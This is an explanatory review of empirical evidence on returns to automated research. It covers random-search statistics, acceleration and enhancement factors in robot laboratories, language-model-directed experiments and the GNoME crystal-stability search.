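# Returns to Automated Research in Science and Engineering: The Empirical Evidence

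## What returns to automated research are and how they are measured

Automated research is the use of software, often connected to laboratory robots or computer simulations, to choose experiments, run them, and choose further experiments based on the results. Chemists use it to find catalysts and reaction conditions, engineers to lay out chips, and machine-learning researchers to tune the programs that train AI models. Its returns are the improvement that each additional unit of effort produces, such as how much better the best catalyst gets after another hundred tests, or how much faster a program runs after another thousand dollars of computing.

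### The search loop and its costs

Most of these systems repeat the same few steps. Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, ran the loop on lists of 2,121 mixed metal oxides, looking for catalysts for the half of water-splitting that releases oxygen. Earlier experiments had measured every oxide on the lists, so they could see what the algorithm missed. The algorithm starts with two oxides picked at random and looks up their measured activity. It fits a statistical model to all the results so far and predicts the activity of every untested oxide, with an uncertainty for each prediction. It then tests the oxide with the highest value of λμ + (1 − λ)σ, where μ is the predicted activity, σ is the uncertainty, and λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and repeats. At λ = 1 it picks the oxide with the highest predicted activity,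 and at λ = 0 the one with the most uncertain prediction. Search that weighs predicted value against uncertainty is called Bayesian optimization.

Systems built on language models run a looser version. In *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical treatment of AI discovery, a model generates candidates, a checker verifies them, and those that pass accumulate in an archive used to retrain the model. The candidates do not come from a fixed list, but the system will not find anything the model has practically no chance of writing.

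Researchers measure the resources a search uses in experiments, processor-hours, dollars or calendar time, and a saving in one unit may not carry over to another. The algorithms that Rohr and colleagues tested save measurements of activity, which the laboratory makes one at a time, but save nothing on synthesis, because the laboratory makes the whole grid of oxides in one batch. If measurement takes half of a project's time and an algorithm cuts it twentyfold, the project finishes only 1.9 times sooner. For this reason, *By how much can closed-loop frameworks accelerate computational materials discovery?* (2022) splits the speed-up of a catalyst search by workflow step. Drawing on earlier work, it attributes a speed-up of 2 to 6 times over grid or random search to the choice of candidates alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, recommends in a 2026 review of capability metrics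 that the budget include every cost, including both running experiments and the AI system's own computing.

### Three questions about returns

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set a language-model agent to improve the code that trains a small language model. Each trial took about five minutes on one chip. Over two days the agent tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut the time needed to reach the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by about 11%. The returns to search budget in this case are the further improvement that more trials would bring, with the agent and the problem held fixed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) discuss the case in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* and expect a second run to add far less than the first. On their account, an agent may do a week of human work on a problem, but running it again does not add another week's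 worth.

Another way to measure returns is to compare two search methods on the same budget. *Post-ageing guided closed-loop discovery of multi-element alloy catalysts for automotive exhaust purification*, a study from March 2026, compared alloys that a model had chosen with alloys chosen at random. Between 27% and 44% of the model's choices beat palladium by a set margin, depending on the measure of activity, against 1% to 3% of the random ones. The gap is large, but it doesn't show how soon either method would stop finding good alloys.

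Some gains also improve the system that found them. In Google's AlphaEvolve, Gemini language models write and revise programs, and one result was a 23% speed-up of a kernel, a small and heavily used routine, in the training of Gemini itself. A better exhaust catalyst, by contrast, does not improve the software that picks the next catalyst. Self-sustaining progress requires much more than the existence of such feedback. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it would require each generation to improve the next by more than the previous generation improved it, with no human help.

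Their model puts all three questions into one formula. Suppose an agent can reach a share λ of the possible improvements to a program (this λ has nothing to do with the setting in Rohr's algorithm) and finds them at a rate k. After spending x, the share still unfound is

λe^(−kx) + (1 − λ).

If λ = 0.6 and each unit of spending halves what is left within reach, the unfound share drops from 100% to 70%, then 55%, then 47.5%, and never goes below 40%. More money moves the agent along this curve. A better agent has a higher λ or k, which produces a new drop in the unfound share. With feedback, the improvements found raise λ for the next agent. The model is simple, and Cunningham and Shetty list what it leaves out, including the scarce computing needed to run the experiments.

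### The best of n random draws

The simplest search method picks candidates uniformly at random, without learning from earlier results, and keeps the best. The result it reaches with a given budget is the random-search baseline against which researchers judge more sophisticated methods. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025) show how to calculate its returns in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*. If F(y) is the share of candidates that score below y, the chance that n independent draws all score below y is F(y)^n. Setting this to one half shows that the median best result lies at the quantile 0.5^(1/n).

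To have even odds of a candidate from the top 1%, then, a searcher needs about 69 draws. The top 0.1% takes about 693, and the top 0.01% about 6,931. Those numbers hold for any large search space. What they buy in score depends on how the scores are distributed:

| Distribution of scores | 1 draw | 69 draws | 693 draws | 6,931 draws | Effect of each further tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 | Cuts the gap to the maximum to a tenth |
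| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 3.72 | Adds 0.76, then 0.63, then less |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 9.21 | Adds 2.30 every time |
| Power law, exponent 2 | 1.41 | 10 | 31.6 | 100 | Multiplies the best by 3.16 every time |

Two equally skilled searchers can get different returns from extra draws if their candidates' scores are distributed differently. If scores are normally distributed, the first 69 draws raise the best score by 2.33 standard deviations over a single draw, and the next 624 raise it by only another 0.76. If scores have a power-law tail, where the share of candidates above y falls as a power of y, the best score keeps growing by a constant factor each time the number of draws is multiplied by the same amount.

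The scale of the score matters as much as the space. The logarithms of the values in the power-law row are 2.30, 3.45 and 4.61, which rise by about 1.15 at each step, while the original values are multiplied by a constant factor. A chemist who records a reaction rate and a colleague who records its logarithm will therefore draw differently shaped curves from the same experiments.

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, proved a general result that separates the frequency of improvements from their size. After K draws, the chance that the next one sets a new record is about 1/K for any continuous distribution. A thousand random trials should therefore produce seven or eight records, and the next thousand about 0.7 on average. Only the size of the records depends on the distribution. The best of K draws grows roughly as the square root of log K for normal scores, as log K for exponential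 scores, and as K^(1/β) for a power law with exponent β.

In practice, it is hard to know which case applies. *Forecasting extreme outcomes*, a forum post on the statistics of maxima, warns that data can look normally distributed in the middle of the range but not in the tails. For example, a normal curve fitted to human height underestimates how extreme the tallest and shortest people are. A pilot study of 50 candidates contains an average of only 0.5 candidates from the top 1%, so it gives little evidence about how good the best of the next thousand will be.

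Because gains diminish, there is also a point at which it makes sense to stop. *Sampling with Costs* (2015) subtracts a fixed amount per draw from the expected best of n normal draws. The second draw adds 0.56 standard deviations on average, the sixth just over 0.10 and the seventh 0.085. With a deduction of 0.1 per draw, someone who must fix the number in advance should take six.

A real system that learns from its results does better than the random search in the table, by an amount that again depends on the space. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, Bayesian optimization's lead over random search peaked after a number of experiments that rose linearly with the steepness of the landscape. The score a real system uses to pick the best result may also be wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies a language model that writes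 many answers and a scoring rule that picks the one with the highest score. The chosen answer is right only if the best-scoring correct answer outscores the best-scoring incorrect one, so the returns to more answers depend on the tails of two score distributions, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, instead of on a single tail.

### Elasticity

Economists summarize returns with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input, with other inputs held fixed. An elasticity below 1 means diminishing returns. The power law in the table has an elasticity of 1/2 at every budget, so doubling the draws multiplies the best score by about 1.41. For exponential scores, the elasticity falls from about 0.22 at 69 draws to 0.11 at 6,931. METR notes that score often rises linearly with the logarithm of spending, as in the exponential case, and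 that a single elasticity describes the whole curve only when returns follow a power law.

An elasticity also requires an output measured on a scale with a natural zero. Going from 20 °C to 22 °C is a rise of 10% in Celsius but 0.7% in kelvins. Benchmark scores often have similarly arbitrary zeros, which is one reason economists who study AI software prefer to measure efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed for a fixed level of performance. They estimate the returns to research effort, r, as the elasticity of efficiency with respect to cumulative research.

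### Counts, best results and value

Many projects report the number of discoveries they made, and this count has its own returns to spending. In the model of Avestimehr and colleagues, the chance of generating the j-th easiest discovery falls as j^(−α), with α above 1. Because the easy discoveries are generated repeatedly, the cost of D distinct discoveries grows as D^α, and the count has an elasticity of 1/α with respect to spending. With α = 2, twice as many distinct discoveries cost four times as much.

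That law describes the number of genuine discoveries. A count that includes errors can keep rising after genuine discoveries have nearly stopped. Suppose half of all candidates are invalid, and the checker passes every valid candidate and 1% of the invalid ones. If 5% of candidates are both valid and new, the archive gains one false discovery for every ten genuine ones. If that share falls to 0.1% as easy discoveries run out, the archive gains five false discoveries for every genuine one, even though the checker's error rate hasn't changed.

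The measured advantage of a method can also depend heavily on whether one counts successes or compares best results. *Where World Models Break* (2026) compared ways of searching for inputs on which a learned simulator fails, with 64 queries per run. Its proposed method passed a severity threshold of 1.60 in 54.7% of runs, about five times the 10.9% for random search. But its average best score was only 4% higher, at 1.572 against 1.512. The success rates differ much more because the threshold lies where a small shift in scores moves many runs across it.

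In the catalyst benchmark, the speedup over random search depends even more on the goal. Rohr and colleagues called an oxide good if it was in the top 1% of its list. For finding any one good oxide, their random-forest model was only 2 to 3 times as fast as random search. This is unsurprising, because random search has even odds of success after about 69 tests and the model needs 10 or more before its predictions are useful. For finding most of the good oxides, many runs were more than 10 times as fast. For learning to predict the activity of all the oxides, the settings that favoured high predicted activity did worse than random choice at every budget, because the algorithm avoided the poor catalysts it needed to learn about. Borg, Muckley and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the performance of machine learning models in materials discovery*, found a similar pattern in simulated searches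 for materials with extreme band gaps (an electronic property). Their models were about twice as fast as random search at finding one target material and about four times as fast at finding five. They also found no clear link between a model's average prediction error and its usefulness in guiding a search.

Economic value differs from these measures because it depends on how widely people use the result. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing. Across a fleet of that size, this small percentage gain is probably worth more than many of the large ones in this literature. Equal gains in a score can also differ in value. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%.

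Jones finds the same divergence in a whole economy. The United States granted its inventors about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, and by 2019 total grants, including those to foreign inventors, had reached 390,000. If the average patent still brought the same proportional improvement, economic growth should have risen about eightfold, but it did not. Jones attributes this to a thin-tailed distribution, in which each new record is a smaller proportional step than the last, though he notes that legal changes may have altered what counts as a patent.

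### How the baseline shapes the result

The enhancement factor, reported in studies of robot laboratories, compares the results two searchers achieve with the same budget. The acceleration factor compares the budgets they need to reach the same result. Both depend on which searcher is used as the baseline.

Rohr and colleagues describe the easiest way to mismeasure acceleration, which is to compare an algorithm with exhaustive testing of an unnecessarily fine grid. If an algorithm finds the best point of a smooth landscape in 20 experiments, it is 5 times as fast as testing every point on a 100-point grid, but the same algorithm is 500 times as fast as testing every point on a 10,000-point grid over the same landscape. The measured acceleration also depends on the target. Adesiji and colleagues list one campaign, a search for tough mechanical structures, at an acceleration of 18 when the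 target is the best result from the grid, and at 56 when it is the best result the algorithm reached within a time budget.

Random search avoids the problem of the over-fine grid and anyone can reproduce it, but it is a weak baseline. *Lecture Notes* (2019), a course text on optimization for machine learning, suggests giving random search twice the budget of the method being tested, and calls this version hard to beat. Rohr and colleagues concede that laboratories rarely choose experiments at random, so a tenfold acceleration over random search may be a much smaller one over a competent chemist.

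## Robot laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving lab, an algorithm picks an experiment, robots prepare and measure the sample, and the algorithm uses the result to pick the next one, with nobody at the bench. Researchers have built such labs for catalysts, solar cells, quantum dots and 3D-printed parts.

### One campaign, step by step

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deliberately simple robot laboratory. The robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water until the mixture absorbs light the same way as a target sample. The algorithm can choose any division of 250 microlitres among the four liquids. This set of possible experiments, called the parameter space, has three dimensions because any three of the volumes determine the fourth.

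The campaign opens with 12 random mixtures. For each one, the robot pipettes the liquids into a small well on a plate, mixes them and passes the plate to an instrument that measures absorbance at three wavelengths. The algorithm then fits a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the result of an experiment without running it. Here the surrogate consists of three Gaussian processes, one per wavelength. A Gaussian process assumes that similar mixtures have similar absorbance, so the uncertainty in its predictions is low near mixtures the robot has already measured and high elsewhere.

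An acquisition rule uses these predictions to choose which mixture to test. Qin and colleagues used a version of expected improvement, the average amount by which an untested mixture would beat the best result so far, counting any shortfall as zero. Suppose the best score so far is 10. A mixture with a predicted score of 10.5 and almost no uncertainty has an expected improvement of 0.5. One with a predicted score of 9 and a standard deviation of 3 has an expected improvement of about 0.76. The rule therefore picks the second mixture, even though it will probably score below the current best.

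The robot makes the chosen mixture, the algorithm refits its model with the new result added, and the cycle repeats until the robot has made 36 more mixtures. Each mixture takes the robot about four and a half minutes and the algorithm 16 seconds, so a campaign lasts about four hours. The first campaign matched its target to within the instrument's accuracy at the 21st mixture and kept improving until about the 35th, with no improvement from the last 13.

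### Acceleration and enhancement factors

The acceleration factor (AF) and the enhancement factor (EF) set such a campaign against a reference method. If n(y) is the number of experiments a method needs to reach a result y, and y(n) is its best result after n experiments, the two factors are:

AF(y) = n_reference(y) / n_algorithm(y)

EF(n) = y_algorithm(n) / y_reference(n)

Here is an invented example, in which a guided search and a random search both try to raise the yield of a chemical reaction:

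| Experiments so far | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 160 | 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best yield, guided search | 40% | 60% | 72% | 76% | 77% | 77% |
| Best yield, random search | 40% | 48% | 54% | 60% | 72% | 76% |
| EF | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.27 | 1.07 | 1.01 |

The guided search reaches a yield of 60% after 10 experiments and the random search after 40, so the AF at 60% is 4. At 72%, the guided search needs 20 experiments and the random search 160, so the AF is 8. At 76%, they need 40 and 480, so the AF is 12.

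The AF triples even though the guided search slows down, because random search slows down more. The guided search gains 4 points of yield per experiment between its 5th and 10th experiments, 1.2 between the 10th and 20th, and 0.2 between the 20th and 40th. Raising the yield from 72% to 76% takes the guided search 20 extra experiments and the random search 320. Random search needs twice as many draws each time the share of candidates above the target halves, and that share shrinks quickly near the highest yields.

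In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, the acceleration factor (AF) kept rising until the algorithm found the optimum. They warn that experimenters therefore can't use it to judge when further experiments have stopped being worthwhile. The AF can be high even when extra search budget yields very little.

The EF, by contrast, rises while the guided search pulls ahead, then falls back towards 1 as the guided search runs out of room to improve and the random search catches up. It also has a ceiling, because no method can beat the best value in the space, and a single random draw reaches the median value half the time. If the best material is only 1.5 times as good as the median one, no algorithm can achieve an EF above 1.5 against random search. The EF also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 to every yield in the table would cut the peak EF from 1.33 to 1.12 but leave every AF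 unchanged.

### What the benchmarks found

Adesiji and colleagues collected the published values of both factors in 2025. Their search for papers on self-driving labs returned 111 studies, but only 40% benchmarked performance directly. The survey covers 42 studies with 63 benchmarks. The acceleration factors range from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6, and tend to be higher in spaces with more dimensions.

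The review's conclusion is that self-driving labs reach top results six times faster than random sampling, on average. But the 33 AFs behind that median do not all use random sampling as the reference. Sorting them by reference gives a different picture:

| Reference method | Number of AFs | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 19 | 5 | 2 to 100 |
| Grid or Latin hypercube | 6 | 35 | 2.5 to 61 |
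| Another algorithm | 6 | 6.5 | 1.4 to 20 |
| People | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 to 1.3 |

A Latin hypercube design spreads a fixed number of experiments evenly over the range of each variable. One of the two comparisons with people tests them against random search, not a learning algorithm.

The high AFs measured against grids and hypercubes deserve suspicion. One of them, 37.5, comes from Smart Dope, a lab that makes quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. The lab first ran 150 experiments in a Latin hypercube across nine variables and reached a quantum yield of 151%. (The yield can exceed 100% because one absorbed photon can lead to more than one emitted photon.) It then trained its algorithm on those 150 results, and four further rounds raised the yield to 158%. The AF of 37.5 is 150 divided by 4, which leaves out the 150 experiments used to train the algorithm. If they are included, the algorithm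 needed 154 experiments to beat the best yield the hypercube found in 150.

The AFs of 18 and 56 mentioned earlier come from Gongora and colleagues' search for tough 3D-printed structures. Their reference was a grid of 600 designs across four variables, each tested three times, for 1,800 tests in all. The AF can change up to threefold depending on whether the repeats count as separate experiments. The EF was only 1.2 because the best structure was not much tougher than what a simpler search could find.

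The AF of 100 comes from MacLeod and colleagues, whose lab, Ada, makes thin palladium films. They wanted films that conduct well and need little heat to produce, so they scored each series of experiments by its hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs its best films cover. The algorithm needed 100 steps to reach the hypervolume that random search reached in 10,000. They ran this comparison in simulation, using a model fitted to experimental data. Within 25 steps the algorithm had twice the hypervolume of random search, which is impressive but much less startling.

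There is good theoretical reason to expect AFs to rise with the number of dimensions, but the published numbers support this only weakly. If the good region covers a tenth of the range of each variable, a random draw hits it one time in 10 with one variable and one time in 10,000 with four. An algorithm that learns which changes improve the result avoids much of this difficulty. Yet among the 19 comparisons with random search, the median AF is 5 for spaces with three or four dimensions and about 6 for those with five or more. Some of the highest values in larger spaces, including Smart Dope's, come from comparisons with hypercubes.

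The finding about EF looks more robust, because Adesiji and colleagues drew it only from comparisons with random search on real experimental data. In those studies the EF peaked at about 10 to 20 experiments per dimension and then declined, although it never fell below 1. The food-colouring task has three dimensions, so its peak would fall between 30 and 60 experiments. The height of the peak varied widely, largely because researchers use "EF" for two different quantities. It lies between 1 and 2 when it compares the best values found, but reaches 23 when it compares the number of good candidates found.

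Most of this evidence comes from replays of old data. The review classes only 7 of the 33 AFs as the product of new physical experiments, but it also reports that one of those studies used the catalyst data of Rohr and colleagues. A replay requires no new experiments, and the researcher knows the true optimum. But the algorithm can choose only from experiments already done, and each result is fixed, including any measurement error.

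### Against human chemists

Comparisons with people are much rarer than comparisons with random search. For the largest comparison with people in the review, Shields and colleagues (2021) recruited 50 expert chemists. Each chemist looked for the conditions that gave the highest yield in a reaction used to join ring-shaped molecules, choosing from a ten-dimensional space that the researchers had already measured. The researchers also ran Bayesian optimization on the same task 50 times.

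Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher than the algorithm's, presumably because the chemists already knew which solvents and catalysts tend to work, whereas the algorithm started without that information. By the 15th experiment, the algorithm's average had overtaken theirs. It found the best conditions in the whole space within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists managed, and it always exceeded a yield of 99% within the 100 experiments it was allowed.

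The algorithm is therefore more useful in longer campaigns. A chemist who can run only five experiments should trust her own judgement, but one who can run 50 should probably use the algorithm. In a much easier problem, with temperature as the only variable, Nakayama and colleagues found that people needed 13 or 14 trials and a well-tuned algorithm needed 10. That is an AF of 1.3, far below those from comparisons with random search or fine grids.

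### Set-up, breakdowns and bad data

AF and EF measure only how well an algorithm chooses experiments. North Carolina State University's *Do AI-driven Chemistry Labs Actually Work?*, which summarizes 2024 proposals by Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani, lists six other things a lab should report. They include how long the lab runs without human help, how long one experiment takes, how reproducible the results are and how much material the lab uses.

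The largest omission is probably the work of building the lab. Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks often ignore the experiments that researchers ran to develop the equipment and set the limits of the parameter space. Suppose a lab has an AF of 6 and a typical campaign takes 20 experiments instead of 120. If set-up took 300 experiments, the lab breaks even after three campaigns, not counting the money spent on robots and engineers. Qin and colleagues report a substantial investment in their food-colouring lab, which they attribute to buying commercial equipment rather than custom-built or cheaper alternatives.

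AI might reduce this cost too. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues had AI agents develop the controls and robot skills for a quantum-dot experiment with 19 robotic stages, a job that usually needs specialist engineers. They say they still have to test whether this reduces engineering effort.

Robot laboratories still break down after they are built. In *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, Sisson (2026) describes how jammed racks and spilled samples stop the robots at night at the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. A graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. Sisson estimates that the lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. This figure measures throughput rather than AF, since a lab can run bad experiments very quickly. Mistakes also do more harm than they do in software. A wrong command can damage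 equipment or waste scarce material (*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, 2026).

Bad measurements do subtler harm because the algorithm learns from them. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to set up and supervise Bayesian optimization. Its task was to mix ethanol and a detergent so that droplets met a surface at an angle of 65°. The control program recorded every failed measurement as 180°, the worst possible result. One early suggestion contained 60% ethanol, more than the robot could dispense, so the program recorded it as 180°. This false result led the algorithm to keep its next eight suggestions below 20% ethanol, although the best mixtures turned out to contain more. Later a backlight shifted slightly, and two measurements near the best results so far failed and were also recorded as 180°.

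The language model eventually traced the problem to the recording rule and proposed treating failures as missing data. By then the campaign had used a large share of its allotted experiments in the wrong part of the search space. Over 27 evaluations, the best angle improved only from 71.4° to 68.1°. A final experiment with the maximum amount of ethanol reached 67.8°, and the system concluded that the two ingredients probably could not reach 65°.

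A search algorithm also can't leave its parameter space, so someone has to decide what goes into it. If the space is too narrow, even the best result in it may be disappointing. But narrowing it wisely makes the search easier, as Adesiji and colleagues point out. Whoever chose the space therefore deserves some of the credit for a fast campaign.

Ordinary noise slows a search as well. In simulations by Adesiji and colleagues, random measurement error made the EF peak later, with the worst delays in the steepest landscapes. Noise also makes apparent improvements below a certain size meaningless.

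### Laboratories directed by language models

In 2026 several groups let a language model choose the experiments or supervise the algorithm that chooses them. Qin and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 choose the mixtures for their food-colouring robot and compared it with Bayesian optimization on the same three targets. They did not tell the model that the task involved colour, so it could not use any knowledge of dyes. The model matched the targets after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 for the first two and failed to match the third within 48. These counts give AFs of 2.1, 1.5 and more than 4.

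Each method had only one attempt per target, so luck may explain part of the gap. The starting points also differed. Bayesian optimization chose its first 12 mixtures at random, while Claude began with five planned ones (an equal blend and each liquid alone). Using Claude for the three campaigns cost $20.83 in total, or about 14 cents per mixture.

Improvement stopped early in these campaigns. Claude's best results came at the 20th, 24th and 15th mixtures, and at least half of every campaign brought no improvement. After its best result, Claude judged that the remaining error was noise and spent most of the rest of each campaign on near-copies of its best mixture, apparently hoping for a lucky measurement.

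A replay of archived data gives a similar AF. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026), an agent searched a set of finished reactions for the one with the highest yield, choosing which to measure. It reached that reaction at about the seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 in random order, which gives an AF of about 2. As with the catalyst lists of Rohr and colleagues, the saving applies only to measurement, because the reactions had already been run.

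Möller and colleagues also ran a longer campaign on a light-driven reaction that attaches a fluorine-containing group to a molecule. The best yield in the first six experiments was 30.0%. Fourteen more, which balanced high yield against low use of materials, raised it to 48.5%. The operator then made yield the only goal, and the first of three further experiments reached 58.8%. The average gain per experiment rose from 1.3 percentage points to 3.4, but the change of goal is a likely cause, so the campaign is poor evidence about diminishing returns.

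The language models cost $109.55 to run, more than the chemistry they directed. Because the campaign stopped after 23 experiments instead of 50, it still cost 13% less than an earlier one on the same equipment in which people directed the Bayesian optimization. For the same spending on consumables, the human-directed campaign had already reached a yield of 63.9%, five points higher than the agent's. The rest of its budget raised the yield by only another 7 points, to 70.9%, which looks like the usual diminishing returns.

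OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports by far the largest of these projects. In cell-free synthesis, an extract of broken-up bacteria makes protein in a test tube from a DNA template. For this project, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks, as they describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. Over six months and six rounds, the model designed 480 plates containing more than 29,000 different recipes. The best recipe produced a test protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best recipe another group had published.

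The lowest cost per gram fell in every round. That would be evidence against diminishing returns if the rounds had been alike, but they were not:

| Round | Plates | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | The model started with no data |
| 2 | 32 | It received the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Staff added ingredients that it had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | It gained internet access, analysis tools and the other group's paper; staff improved the DNA and the extract |
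| 5 | 62 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | A rubric written by experts helped select its designs |

Performance jumped in the fourth round, but almost everything changed at once in that round, so it is impossible to tell from these data what another round would have achieved with the same model, ingredients and tools.

Part of the headline saving also came from decisions made outside the search. About half of the drop in cost per gram came from higher protein output and half from cheaper reactions. The reactions were cheaper mostly because they used less extract and DNA, the two most expensive ingredients. The laboratory's standard protocol fixed both amounts, at 25% extract and 5 nanomolar DNA, compared with the other group's 30% and about 8.7 nanomolar, and GPT-5 optimized the rest of the recipe.

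People also did much of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols and prepared and loaded the ingredients. In the first round, repeated measurements of the same recipe varied by more than 40%, and staff had to adjust the stock solutions to bring typical variation down to 17%. GPT-5 made few fatal errors. Only two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws, and in one of those, a unit conversion mistake left nothing but two sugars in the wells.

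The returns to these experiments depend partly on whether the models learn from them. If a model relies mostly on what it knew beforehand, extra results won't improve its later choices. Möller and colleagues cite a test by Gupta and colleagues, who replaced the measured results with randomly shuffled ones and found that the agents performed about as well as before. This can't be true of every system, because Claude had no prior knowledge to fall back on in the food-colouring task and fitted curves to its data. In *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, 张 (2026) describes a Google prototype that also changed course in response to evidence. In a screen involving the protein myoglobin, the system mistook a molecule for an improvement until control experiments showed that the molecule did not recognize its target. The system then revised its design rules and did better in the next round, though researchers still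 checked its plans and supervised the robots.

Chemists outperformed a language model in the hardest test so far. In July 2026 Cooper and colleagues, whose results Möller and colleagues summarize, gave a team of chemists and a language model 160 experiments each to find a catalyst in a 25-dimensional space. The model tried only a narrow group of recipes and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. The chemists explored more widely and found a catalyst that was more active on average than the best from either of the model's two runs. But they spent 34.7 person-hours thinking, compared with about one hour for the model, which also completed experiments twice as fast.

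## Computational prediction of new materials

Ginkgo's robots took six months to test 29,000 recipes. A computer search for new crystals can consider more than a billion candidates, because a program estimates the energy of each one without anyone having to make it. The search produces a list of compounds that should be stable. Chemists then have to make them and find uses for them, which is much slower.

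### How a model predicts stability

A crystal is stable if rearranging its atoms into another crystal or a mixture of crystals would not lower their energy. To check this for compounds of two elements, researchers plot the energy per atom of every known compound against its composition and draw a line, called the convex hull, like a string pulled tight under the points. Compounds on the line are stable, while a compound above it will tend to break down into the substances at either end of the line segment below it.

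Suppose two elements, A and B, each have an energy of 0, and the compound AB has an energy of −1 electronvolt (eV) per atom. The four atoms in a new compound, A₃B, could form one unit of AB and two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −0.5 eV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −0.55 eV per atom, it is stable, and the hull now passes through it. If its energy is −0.45 eV per atom, it lies 0.05 eV, or 50 millielectronvolts (meV), per atom above the hull and will tend to separate into AB and A.

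Because these margins are small, the energies have to be accurate. Researchers usually calculate them with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics. Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?* that the computing time for DFT rises with the cube of the number of electrons, so a crystal with twice as many electrons in its repeating unit takes about eight times as long. A neural network trained on DFT results is much faster, because its computing time rises only in proportion to the size of the system.

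Large searches combine the two methods. The network screens all the candidates, DFT checks the most promising ones, and its results become training data for the next network.

### GNoME's six rounds

The best-known search of this kind is Google DeepMind's GNoME (graph networks for materials exploration). Merchant, Batzner and colleagues ran it for six rounds in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023). They trained the first network on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of crystals and their computed properties. The network represents a crystal as a graph, with a node for each atom and a link between nearby atoms, and predicts the crystal's total energy.

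Merchant and colleagues generated candidates in two ways. In the first, they replaced some or all of the atoms of one element in a known crystal with atoms of a similar element, which produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project. Ten networks predicted each candidate's energy, and the team used the disagreement among them to estimate the prediction's uncertainty. From the candidates with a predicted energy within 50 meV per atom of the hull, they took the best structure for each chemical formula and checked it with DFT. In the second, they started from a formula alone. If a network scored the formula as promising, they generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms and used DFT to test whether any of them settled into a stable crystal.

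After each round, the team retrained the networks on the new DFT results and added the new stable crystals to the set they modified to make candidates. The next round therefore had more crystals to modify and networks that filtered candidates better.

| Measure | At the start | After six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted energy | 21 meV per atom | 11 meV per atom |
| Hit rate, candidates with a structure | Under 6% | Over 80% |
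| Hit rate, candidates with only a formula | Under 3% | 33% |
| Known stable crystals | 48,000 | 421,000 |

The hit rate, the share of DFT-checked candidates that turned out to be stable, improved steadily over the six rounds. Finding one stable crystal takes about 17 checks at a hit rate of 6% and 1.25 at 80%, so the yield per check rose at least thirteenfold. The hit rate has to level off soon, because even a perfect filter would yield only a quarter more stable crystals per check than a filter with an 80% hit rate.

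Accuracy improved much more slowly than the hit rate. Merchant and colleagues found that the error fell as a power law in the amount of training data, and expected further rounds to reduce it more. The stable crystals they found amount to about 30 times the original training set, while the error only halved. This suggests each doubling of the data cut the error by about 12%, though the estimate is rough, partly because the two errors come from different sets of test materials. The network also became more accurate on randomly generated crystals, which differ from the modified known crystals in its training data.

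Part of the improvement for candidates with only a formula came from cleaner data rather than more data. Many of the random arrangements failed to settle into any crystal, so for some formulas the lowest energy found was far too high. The team therefore trained a network only on formulas with at least ten completed runs. This network reached the 33% hit rate, and its error was 40 meV per atom, compared with 60 for the earlier kind of network.

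The final count also depends on what the new crystals are compared with. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the Materials Project, but only 381,000 (about 17%) stayed on the hull when the new crystals were compared with each other. Since the hit rate uses the Materials Project as its reference, it includes crystals that other GNoME crystals later displaced from the hull. Even so, 381,000 is far more than the roughly 13,000 stable crystals that other groups added between 2021 and 2023.

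The gains varied widely by application. The number of known stable layered materials, which interest electronics researchers, rose from about 1,000 to 52,000. The search also found 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier study. But in one family of lithium-manganese oxides that might replace a standard battery material, it added only 15 candidates to the nine already known.

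### Returns to more data and larger models

Later work suggests that GNoME's smooth power law does not hold generally. Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026), in *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, trained networks to predict how metals respond to light, using calculations for 201,361 metals. With small training sets, each doubling of the data cut the error by 10% to 12%. Above a threshold between 27,000 and 52,000 materials, depending on the network, each doubling cut the error by about 24%. Großmann and colleagues suggest that a network learns only broad trends from small datasets and needs larger ones to learn the details.

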